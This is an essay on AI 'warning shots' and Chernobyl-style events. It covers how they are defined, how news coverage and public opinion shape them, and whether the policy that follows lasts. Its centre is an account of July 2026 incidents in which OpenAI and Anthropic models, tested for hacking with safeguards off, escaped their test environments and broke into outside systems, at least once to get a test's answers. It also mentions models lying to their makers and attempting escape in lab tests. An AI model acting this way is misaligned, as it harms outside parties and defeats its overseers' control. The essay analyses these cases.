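# Warning events and the fear of sudden AI catastrophe: news coverage, public opinion and whether policy change lasts

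## The expectation that one event will change everything

Many people who study artificial intelligence, and some who build it, expect that a single event will make its dangers obvious and that governments will then act. They call the event a "warning shot" or a "Chernobyl moment", after the reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. Someone who expects such an event has less reason to press for rules now and more reason to have draft rules ready for when it happens.

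In February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author of a standard textbook on AI, said the head of an AI company had told him privately that the best case would be "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes a fuller version from a podcast, in which the executive doubts that governments will step in before such a disaster and thinks the alternative is a later catastrophe, much bigger and perhaps irreversible. Competition underlies this view. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's belief that every leading chief executive wants to "disarm", but that one who did so alone would lose out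 to rivals and lose their job.

Russell does not name the executive in either account, so nobody can check the wording or ask how seriously he meant it. The story is some evidence that the idea circulates near the top of the industry, but not that governments behave this way. An executive who says that only a disaster can stop the race is also giving a reason for his own decision to continue.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

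A warning shot is an event that people take as a sign that a far worse catastrophe is possible. An AI system's failed attempt to take over a data centre would be one if people took it as such a sign. The event can itself be a disaster, as long as it is less severe than the catastrophe people fear. For someone who fears human extinction, an accident on the scale of Chernobyl could be a warning shot, because almost everyone would survive to learn from it.

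The fire alarm is an older image in writing about AI. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Eight groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room, and five of the groups did nothing about it, even once they were coughing. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky attributes this to people checking one another's faces before they react, while everyone tries to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

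Yudkowsky argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work) will have no such alarm, because every milestone can be interpreted in two ways. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than they had supposed. The record since then supports him on this narrow point. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving as proposed signs of imminent general intelligence, and AI has passed them all without wide agreement that the moment had come. The researcher Katja Grace (2021) disputed the larger argument. She argued that people often ignore real fire alarms, and that concern about a danger usually spreads without one, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment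 by speaking early. If Grace is right, the lack of an alarm matters less than Yudkowsky thought.

It is unclear who first wrote of "warning shots" in this sense. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) uses the phrase only in passing, halfway through the second part, without defining it or suggesting that it is new. Yudkowsky had used the same naval image two years earlier, when he counted AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, among some "maybe/maybe-not shots across the bow". A commenter on the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also vaguely recalls that the terminology may have come up in conversations with the technologist Eric Drexler. Christiano's essay is therefore an early written use, but it has not been shown to be the first.

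"What Failure Looks Like", by Paul Christiano, is an odd founding text for the hope now attached to the phrase "warning shot". Christiano does say that society may fail to respond until it has had a clear warning shot, but he adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, the medium-sized ones that might have served as warnings may never arrive. The first part of the essay describes a slow loss of human influence as institutions pursue whatever is easy to measure, with no warning shot and perhaps no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. This is an example of accumulative risk, in which danger builds through many small changes without a decisive event.

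In March 2020, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) explicitly defined a warning shot as an event that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people (governments, AI researchers and so on) who were then sceptical of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as clever as a very smart politician, which escapes, sets out to conquer the world and gets as far as North Korea. He thought such an event unlikely because the range of ability between a system too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail is narrow, and a system in that range would probably notice this and bide its time.

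One critic replied that the bar was too high, since by that standard COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot about pandemics. The critic expected many lesser scandals, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users. Developers would probably eliminate these one by one until the only failures left were those of patient, treacherous AIs. The earlier scandals would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them.

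Writers have since used "warning shot" in different senses. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies it to cases where humans notice and correct a comparatively weak AI system's attempt to gain power, including attempts that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained setting. The EA Forum's wiki reserves the term for global catastrophes and uses "warning sign" for anything milder, even a persuasive book. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, adds the requirement that the event lead to effective action.

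| Source | What counts as a warning shot | Must there be serious harm? | Must minds change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An event that converts over half of the sceptics | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking by a weaker system that people catch and correct | No | No |
| EA Forum wiki | A global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones | Yes | Yes |
| AISafety.info, broad sense | Any AI-caused event that inspires concern | No | Yes |
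| AISafety.info, narrow sense | An AI-caused event with consequences such as mass death | Yes | Yes |

Whether warning shots lead to action depends partly on how they are defined. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, points out that AI models had already lied to their makers and tried to escape their servers in laboratory tests, and that the world responded with a "collective shrug". At least some of those incidents were warning shots by Carlsmith's definition, so under that definition warning shots do not reliably produce action. Kokotajlo's definition excludes them because the sceptics stayed sceptical. The more of the response a definition includes, the closer the claim that "a warning shot will make people act" comes to being true by definition, and the less useful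 it is for predicting how people will respond to the next event.

### Six links

The expectation that one event will change everything depends on a sequence of steps. After the event, people settle on an interpretation of it, news coverage carries that interpretation to the public, opinion shifts, officials put the problem on their agenda, and a rule follows and lasts. Any of these steps can fail even if all the earlier ones succeed.

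The event may not come, or may come too late. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect fewer warnings as systems improve, because a more capable system is better at predicting which bad behaviour humans will catch. A quiet period could therefore mean that the problem is solved or that the systems have learned what gets noticed. Also, not every warning shot attracts wide attention. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to fuel shortages, panic buying and direct White House involvement, was a focusing event. An escape attempt that a laboratory stops and describes in a technical appendix may be a warning shot to specialists, but it is not a focusing event.

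How people interpret an event depends on its frame, the choice of what the event is about, which suggests a cause, someone to blame and a remedy. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face in 2026, Gardels wrote of a model that "went rogue", which suggests limiting the building of such models. A security engineer could describe the same break-in as the result of a badly sealed test environment, and the remedy would then be to seal it better. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the general point when discussing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile conversations drew attention in 2023. In a remark quoted in a comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what one person reads as a warning, another reads as a minor bug that is easy to patch.

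Turning-point framing presents AI risk as something that one sudden event will reveal or decide. The forum post *Warning shots* is a clear example. Its author ignored the risks of an unhealthy habit until a blood test showed alarming numbers, then changed course almost at once, and concludes that people need "a single event" to force them to face where they are heading. The analogy leaves out most of the steps between a warning and a change of course. The patient trusted the test, bore the risk personally and could change the habit without anyone's consent. A government that receives a frightening report about AI has to persuade other people of what it means, and then get companies and rival states to accept the burden of responding.

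How much coverage an event gets depends on more than its seriousness. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares the cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States with the one that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015. The Ukrainian attack was technically more sophisticated but left little lasting impression outside the security community. People remember the Colonial Pipeline attack because they could not buy petrol, even though it did not reach the pipeline's control systems.

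Public opinion on AI can shift without affecting how people vote if the issue has low salience. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues, which differs from how worried they say they are when asked. A voter may tell a pollster that AI frightens her and then choose a candidate based on food prices. Opinion can also shift against restraint. According to the same forum post, a pandemic that someone created with AI's help would strengthen the case for AI in medicine and pandemic defence, if investigators could trace it to AI.

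Officials have time to work on only a few problems at once, and the policy agenda is the short list of problems they are actively working on at a given moment. A ministry may know of two hundred risks and have staff drafting rules on six. A policy window is a brief period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. When an event opens a window, the policy that gets through may be one that was already prepared, even if it has little to do with the event. If Anyone Builds It cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which members of the US government who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq had their opportunity, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.

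People who expect one event to change everything take the last link for granted more often than any other. COVID-19 drew the whole world's attention to pandemics, and a laboratory accident remained a possible cause. Yet by August 2025, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unfettered worldwide, and the subject had become more partisan. The example obviously serves the supplement's case for acting now, but it does show fairly clearly that attention can come without rules. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which also favours acting now, grades possible events on whether they are likely, timely, visceral, sudden, unexpected, traceable to AI and apt to turn people against its development, and lists as an eighth condition that a policy response be available. All eight conditions concern getting a response,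 and none covers whether it would still exist two years later.

A long chain can be likely to fail even when each link is likely to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it have held. The whole chain then has about a 26% chance of holding (0.8⁶). This estimate is crude, partly because some links can be bypassed. A government can act on a confidential briefing, for example, without news coverage or a shift in public opinion. A single link that almost always fails would also matter more than all the others together, which is a reason to examine each link separately.

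### What counts as lasting

After most alarms somebody announces something, so the last link needs a stricter test than whether governments "responded". A durable governance change is a rule, body or budget that someone creates after an event, and that still operates and still binds someone once attention has gone. Four checks pick it out:

1. Is it binding? Someone must be able to enforce it against a company or an agency that would rather not comply. A summit declaration fails here, and so does a voluntary pledge, even one that its signatories happen to be keeping.
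2. Is it in force one year after its adoption, and again after two? A statute whose start date keeps slipping fails, however strict its text.
3. Does it have staff and money? An inspectorate with broad legal powers and four employees exists mainly on paper.
4. Has anyone weakened or repealed it? Amendments, exemptions and budget cuts all count. Replacement by a stricter rule does not.

The four checks are designed to measure only whether a rule survives. A rule can pass them all and still do little good, because it may be aimed at the wrong thing. Carlsmith warns of a similar technical problem, in which a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that its trainers can detect. The two-year mark is a compromise. It is long enough for the news to have moved on and for at least one new budget, but some rules end in their fifth year, and a law with a long phase-in can fail the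 second check and still matter later. It is too early to apply the checks to recent events, since measures that governments adopted after the public alarm about AI in September 2026 cannot reach even the one-year check before the autumn of 2027.

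## How an event comes to be read as a turning point

People can disagree about what an event means even when it has killed thousands. The essay under which Gwern's remark about warning shots appeared gives an invented example. An AI system that runs intensive-care equipment concludes that its patients would suffer less and cost less if they were dead, and it kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has settled on an explanation and moved on, and some of those who accept the finding start a debate about end-of-life care.

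The author made up this story to show a warning failing, so it proves little by itself. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a real incident that led to a change. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's image-cropping algorithm kept McConnell both times. Other users repeated the test with their own pictures, including some of characters from *The Simpsons*. Journalists reprinted the screenshots, and Twitter dropped the algorithm.

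Shaffer Shane concludes that people construct AI incidents rather than discover them. Someone points out a feature that others had overlooked, a crowd starts examining it, and they describe it as a harm that the company ought to fix. Shaffer Shane bases this account on one case and offers it as a set of hypotheses. In that case, the test probably spread because anyone with a Twitter account could repeat it. Outsiders cannot repeat an AI company's internal tests of unreleased models, so the public depends heavily on the company's own description of what happened.

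### Is the term circular?

Gwern objects to the term "warning shot" because its definition is circular. If the term covers whatever event convinces the person using it, then a sceptic who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has promised only to do so once something convinces them. Nobody can hold the sceptic to that promise, because it does not commit them to any particular event.

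Gwern counts an event as a warning only if it does no serious harm, and as a disaster otherwise, so anyone who wants to dismiss a warning can point out that nothing terrible happened. Gwern compares such warnings to the near misses of the Cold War, when commanders more than once came close to launching nuclear weapons. Some people regard those episodes as narrow escapes, while others see them as evidence that the danger was never great, since no city was destroyed. A weak AI system's attempt to deceive or threaten will also tend to look clumsy. People found the Bing chatbot's threats funny because it couldn't carry them out.

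Warning signs look clearer after a disaster than they did before it. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* lists the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger's seals in cold weather, the bad mortgages that piled up before 2008, and the analyses that predicted a tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant. Once disaster arrives, "what was once ambiguous suddenly looks unmistakable". The pattern is real, but such examples are chosen in hindsight, and nobody compiles a similar list of engineers' memos that warned of failures that never happened.

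One reply to the circularity objection is to fix the criteria before the event. Two publications had done this for loss of control before the break-ins of July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (February 2026) defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by severity. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

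The two standards classify the break-in at Hugging Face differently. OpenAI's models went well outside their limits and continued for days, which arguably meets the institute's definition while it lasted. The known damage was small and Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so it falls short of "bounded". Anyone who had committed to that grade in advance would have had to say in July that the event did not qualify, however alarming it felt. The criterion is therefore not circular, because it can produce a result its supporters don't want.

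Criteria of this kind bind only the people who accept them beforehand, and few ministers or voters have. People can also dispute whether an event meets them, since "can no longer prevent" might mean that the operator was unable to act or only that the operator was not looking. The institute expects loss of control to come "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase it borrows from Hemingway, and the gradual part may contain no event that anyone could judge to be a turning point.

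### Eight conditions for a warning that works

The eight conditions in the forum post from the summer of 2026 were also fixed in advance, but they test whether people will respond, not whether the danger is real. A timely event comes while prevention is still possible. Suddenness matters because people get used to a series of small steps and never share a moment of alarm. The event also has to be unexpected, because people who had fully predicted it would have no reason to re-examine their beliefs.

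For attribution, the post requires only that people believe AI was responsible, even if it was not. It uses "backlash" to mean hostility to further AI development. Its gradings omit the eighth condition, an available policy, because that condition depends very little on the event itself.

| Condition | AI-caused pandemic | AI cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and timely | Plausible, but the emergency could consume governments' attention while AI development continues | Plausible, since attackers already use AI agents, though defenders may get ahead |
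| Visceral | Yes | Yes, because a service that people depend on stops |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, because people may get used to a rising number of attacks |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the harm, or the AI's part in it, is exceptional |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| Backlash | Unlikely | Doubtful |

According to the post, a pandemic would be a less effective warning about AI than it first appears, because it would be hard to attribute to AI and unlikely to cause a strong backlash against it. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and it would be even harder to show that AI had helped someone make a pathogen. An AI company's records might show this, if the company had kept them and chose to hand them over. Even then, governments would probably want more AI for vaccines and surveillance.

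A cyberattack is easier to attribute to AI, because an autonomous attacker can leave signs such as code changes made faster than a person could make them. But the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. If a hostile state were behind the attack, the public would probably be angry at that state, not at the technology's developers.

The backlash condition reflects the post's goal of halting the development of more capable general AI. An official who thinks better defences are the right answer would count the same reaction as a success. The list may also separate persuasion from evidence more than intended. An event could meet all eight conditions and still mislead people about the danger, for example if AI got the blame for an attack that humans carried out unaided.

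### How far one incident should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to separate what an event shows from how it feels. The observer starts with odds that the danger is real and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not:

new odds = old odds × P(event, if the danger is real) / P(event, if it is not)

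Suppose two people both start with a 10% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The figures in this example are illustrative. The first person thinks there was a 40% chance that an AI system would have broken out of a test by now if the danger is real, and a 5% chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 8, so the odds become 8 to 9 and the probability rises to about 47%. The second person has worked in computer security and thinks badly sealed test environments leak whether or not the danger is real, so the two chances are 60% and 50%. The ratio is 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the probability rises to about 12%.

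Both read the same report and calculated correctly, but they disagree about how often such events would happen in a world where AI is not especially dangerous. A vivid account of the break-in does not help answer that question, but a record of how often test environments fail, and of what weaker models did when those environments failed, would help a good deal.

Somebody who was already 90% confident and accepts the ratio of 8 moves to about 99%, a change too small for others to notice. People who had long predicted such an incident are roughly in this position. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the Hugging Face break-in as just a matter of time (CSET, *Helen Toner*, 2026). The event is still evidence for people who doubted the prediction, even if the forecaster expected it.

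Repeated incidents could bring the two observers closer together. A second event with a ratio of 8 would raise the first observer's probability to about 88%, while the observer with a ratio of 1.2 would need about a dozen incidents to reach even odds. Both figures rest on the strong assumption that the incidents are independent. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and a shared industry habit of testing models with their safeguards off would help to explain both companies' cases. Multiplying the ratios as if the cases were unrelated would overstate the evidence.

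The calculation also assumes that everyone is testing the same claim. One break-in can be strong evidence that AI companies run careless tests but weak evidence that AI systems will escape human control. Choosing which of these claims to test means choosing a frame, and people usually do that before they estimate any probabilities.

### The break-ins of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned off. The models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get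 the answers to the test.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the access.

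For five days the Hugging Face break-in was understood as a crime by an unknown attacker, and after that as a company's test gone wrong. New information explains that change, but not the disagreement that followed, in which people who accepted roughly the same facts drew different conclusions. Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) presented the event as a machine's revolt, while a day later an insurance trade publication ran *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

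Those who saw a loss of control stressed that no human had chosen the target. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said that no human was in the loop, nobody had intended the attack and it did real harm. The title of 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* includes the conclusion that "we are losing control of AI agents". On this view, the remedy is to limit what companies build or how fast they build it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argued that computer security will take years to catch up with AI capabilities, so escapes will probably continue unless somebody deliberately slows development. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligence.

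Many computer security specialists saw the episode as a lapse. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed "OpenAI's sloppiness". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by Governance Intelligence, objected that talk of a rogue AI hides a human decision to switch off particular safeguards.

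Klonick, a law professor, uses this view to argue for compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal testing. People can support these measures without believing that models are about to rebel. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a legal "kill switch" for AI, which she thinks is aimed at an overpowerful machine and so doesn't address the carelessness of companies.

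A third group concluded that defenders needed more AI, and sooner. In its July statement, OpenAI said that models with advanced hacking skills should help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, and invited defenders to apply for access. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without restrictions, because closed models refuse a lot of legitimate security work. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, saw the episode as a reason for Europe to become self-sufficient in AI faster, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. But Robert Trager, of the University of Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models, which he thought would oblige them to protect the public.

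People used the phrase "warning shot" for different dangers. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) used it for a warning to those who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used it for a warning about models that take actions their users do not want. A politician could agree with both that a warning shot had occurred and still not know whether to restrict the models or buy them.

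The word "rogue" caused similar confusion. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says that the agent did not go rogue, because it was given a task and cheated at it. Hobbhahn says in the same article that it was "definitely rogue", meaning that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. The two barely differ about what happened, since Woodward is denying malice and Hobbhahn does not allege it.

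Commentators disagree more substantially about whether a competent company would have prevented the break-in. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, thought the test was neither well isolated nor well monitored, and was surprised that OpenAI had only just begun to check an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security start-up Abundant Security, replied in effect that such tests had been normal for years and that the models had changed. If Saxe is right, the practice used to be safe and became unsafe because the models improved, so carelessness alone does not explain the break-in. Anthropic's review weakens his point somewhat. The earliest cases it found had gone unnoticed for about three months, so the lack of known accidents in earlier years may mean only that nobody had checked.

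Anthropic described its own cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. A good deal supports this description. The Claude models were in an environment that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and their instructions said it was not connected, whereas OpenAI's models found their own way out. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also attributed the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Fortune (2026), however, presented Anthropic as the second major laboratory that month to admit to real-world autonomous hacks.

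Anthropic's label also leaves out the fact that one of the three models recognised that it had reached real systems and continued anyway. Better containment would have hidden this behaviour but not corrected it. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by that, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are too few to show a trend.

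The companies had an interest in how people understood the events. Klonick argues that OpenAI's apology worked as an advertisement because it presented a containment failure as an achievement of the model. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team. Platformer called the idea of a marketing stunt ridiculous, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for several days and that law enforcement had become involved. Klonick does not think OpenAI staged anything either. Her narrower point holds despite Platformer's reply, since a company can suffer a real failure and still describe it in the most flattering way.

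OpenAI's description of the incident changed over the summer. In July it called the models "hyperfocused" on their test. On 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and wrote that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The August description is more significant because it concedes a fault in the models as well as in the test environment. But OpenAI also sells safeguards and defensive tools, so it has something to gain if people see the incident as a warning.

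Measured against the eight conditions, the Hugging Face break-in was unusually strong on attribution, because the developer confessed. It was weak on viscerality, because it caused no power cuts and the victim was another AI company rather than ordinary people, which Hobbhahn thought was lucky for OpenAI. It was mixed on backlash, because one of the main responses was a demand for more capable defensive AI.

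Serious stakes do not guarantee attention either. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology world was too absorbed in imaginary doomsdays to care about a real scare between two nuclear powers.

Even people who want to learn from an incident may struggle to do so if they cannot examine it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares this situation with Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood rockets well enough to work out what had gone wrong and change the design. Researchers have no comparable understanding of why a large AI model does what it does, so they may agree that something went wrong but disagree about what to change.

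### Chernobyl, Hindenburg, Sputnik

When the facts leave room for disagreement, people often compare the event to an older one. They use the comparison to predict what the public will do, then base a policy on that prediction.

People can use Chernobyl to argue for at least two AI policies. In May 2026 Stuart Russell told a conference in Singapore that after an AI disaster on that scale people would say "shut it down", and the trillions of dollars invested in AI would go to waste. He proposes making developers prove beforehand that their systems are safe enough, as makers of medicines and aircraft must, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*.

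*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS that Just Security also published, uses the same accident to argue on behalf of the industry. It warns that a backlash like the one that followed nuclear accidents, when reactor building collapsed, could cripple American AI and let China overtake it. It therefore recommends "lightweight oversight", with expert government testing and a central system for reporting incidents. Russell and CNAS both want to act before a disaster, which they warn would be expensive for the industry, but Russell would put the burden of proof on developers, while CNAS wants to spare them heavy regulation.

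Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers the comparison with the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that he thinks a comparable moment for AI "very plausible", because commercial pressure pushes companies to release products they have not tested enough. Futurism quotes him as saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on". The comparison is a reasonable warning to companies about haste but less convincing as a forecast. Travellers who gave up airships could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane, but firms that gave up AI would have nothing similar to turn to, which also weakens Russell's "shut it down".

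Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, suggests the opposite forecast. Americans took it as a sign that they were falling behind and competed harder. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek R1, a strong and cheap Chinese model, "AI's Sputnik moment". Wildberger's call for European self-sufficiency follows the same logic, although it was prompted by an accident rather than a rival's success.

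In Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026), Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compared the Hugging Face break-in to the Morris Worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recounts how the worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The comparison suggests a standing body to handle incidents, a more modest aim than a ban or a race.

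| Analogy | Who draws it | Expected reaction | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Russell | The public demands a shutdown | Developers prove safety before release |
| Chernobyl | Just Security | Backlash cripples the industry and helps China | Light oversight and incident reporting now |
| Hindenburg | Wooldridge | People abandon the technology | More testing before release |
| Sputnik | Andreessen | Rivals compete harder | Faster development at home |
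| Morris Worm | Joyce | Defenders organise | A permanent incident response body |

The nuclear comparisons have drawn the most criticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use them, lists the main differences: AI is software, not a physical material, it advances faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. The review still finds the history useful, partly because researchers can learn even from a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) is more critical, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

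A single event can support several of these analogies. An American company's models broke into Hugging Face, and people who want to draw a comparison with Chernobyl can point to that. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, American models refused much of the work, so the staff turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw that as the policy problem and argued that the United States should support open models that could compete with China's.

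## How news coverage selects and amplifies sudden danger

Most people learn about AI incidents from the news, so reporters and editors help decide whether the public hears about an event and which interpretation it hears. The break-ins of July 2026 received plenty of coverage. Much more attention came in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone, although the resignation involved no new accident. Research on news and risk, most of it older than modern AI, helps explain how a statement could attract more attention than an event.

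### What makes a danger newsworthy

In 1965 the researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed twelve features that help an event become news, and several favour sudden, personal danger. An event is easier to report if it begins and ends between one edition and the next, which is why a murder suits a daily newspaper better than a slow rise in poverty. Events are also more likely to become news if they are bad and unexpected, and if reporters can describe them as the actions of particular people, especially famous ones. Accumulative risk has few of these features. For example, if a bank's software wrongly turns down slightly more applicants every month, no single month's figure is newsworthy.

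Press attention to AI incidents is very uneven. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports. Incidents had about five reports each on average, but the number ranged from one to 58. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that the database contains too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones. A rise in entries could mean that AI is causing more harm per use, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested. People who judge the danger of AI by how often it appears in the news have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart.

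*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, explains why audiences respond to some dangers more than others. It draws on surveys in which Americans ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings roughly followed annual deaths from each hazard, but the other respondents' rankings did not, even though they too estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year.

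Slovic found that they were responding to other qualities, which he grouped under two headings. "Dread" covers hazards that people feel unable to control and that could kill many at once. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

Slovic also noticed that people treat some accidents as signals. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand trains but may take the reactor accident as a sign of worse to come. This is very close to the idea of a warning shot. Slovic did not think the reaction foolish, since a small accident may reveal that the operators do not understand their own technology. AI would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity,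 although the surveys long predate it.

### From signal to alarm

Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and colleagues described how such a signal grows in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends each receive information about an event, select part of it, add an interpretation and pass it on. The signal can become stronger or weaker at each of these "stations". Repetition, public disagreement among experts and dramatic wording tend to strengthen it. People then act on what they have heard, for example by selling shares or demanding a ban, and their reactions become news. The process can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues thought that indoor radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, was one of the hazards that received too little attention.

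Abraham and colleagues give a small example from their own field. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that said deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The post may well have been right about fraud, but it was not a study, and no one could tell that from the headline alone.

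In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a further mechanism, the availability cascade. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. News coverage makes examples easier to think of, so more people believe in the danger and talk about it, which produces more coverage. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming ignorant or callous. Activists and companies can start a cascade on purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

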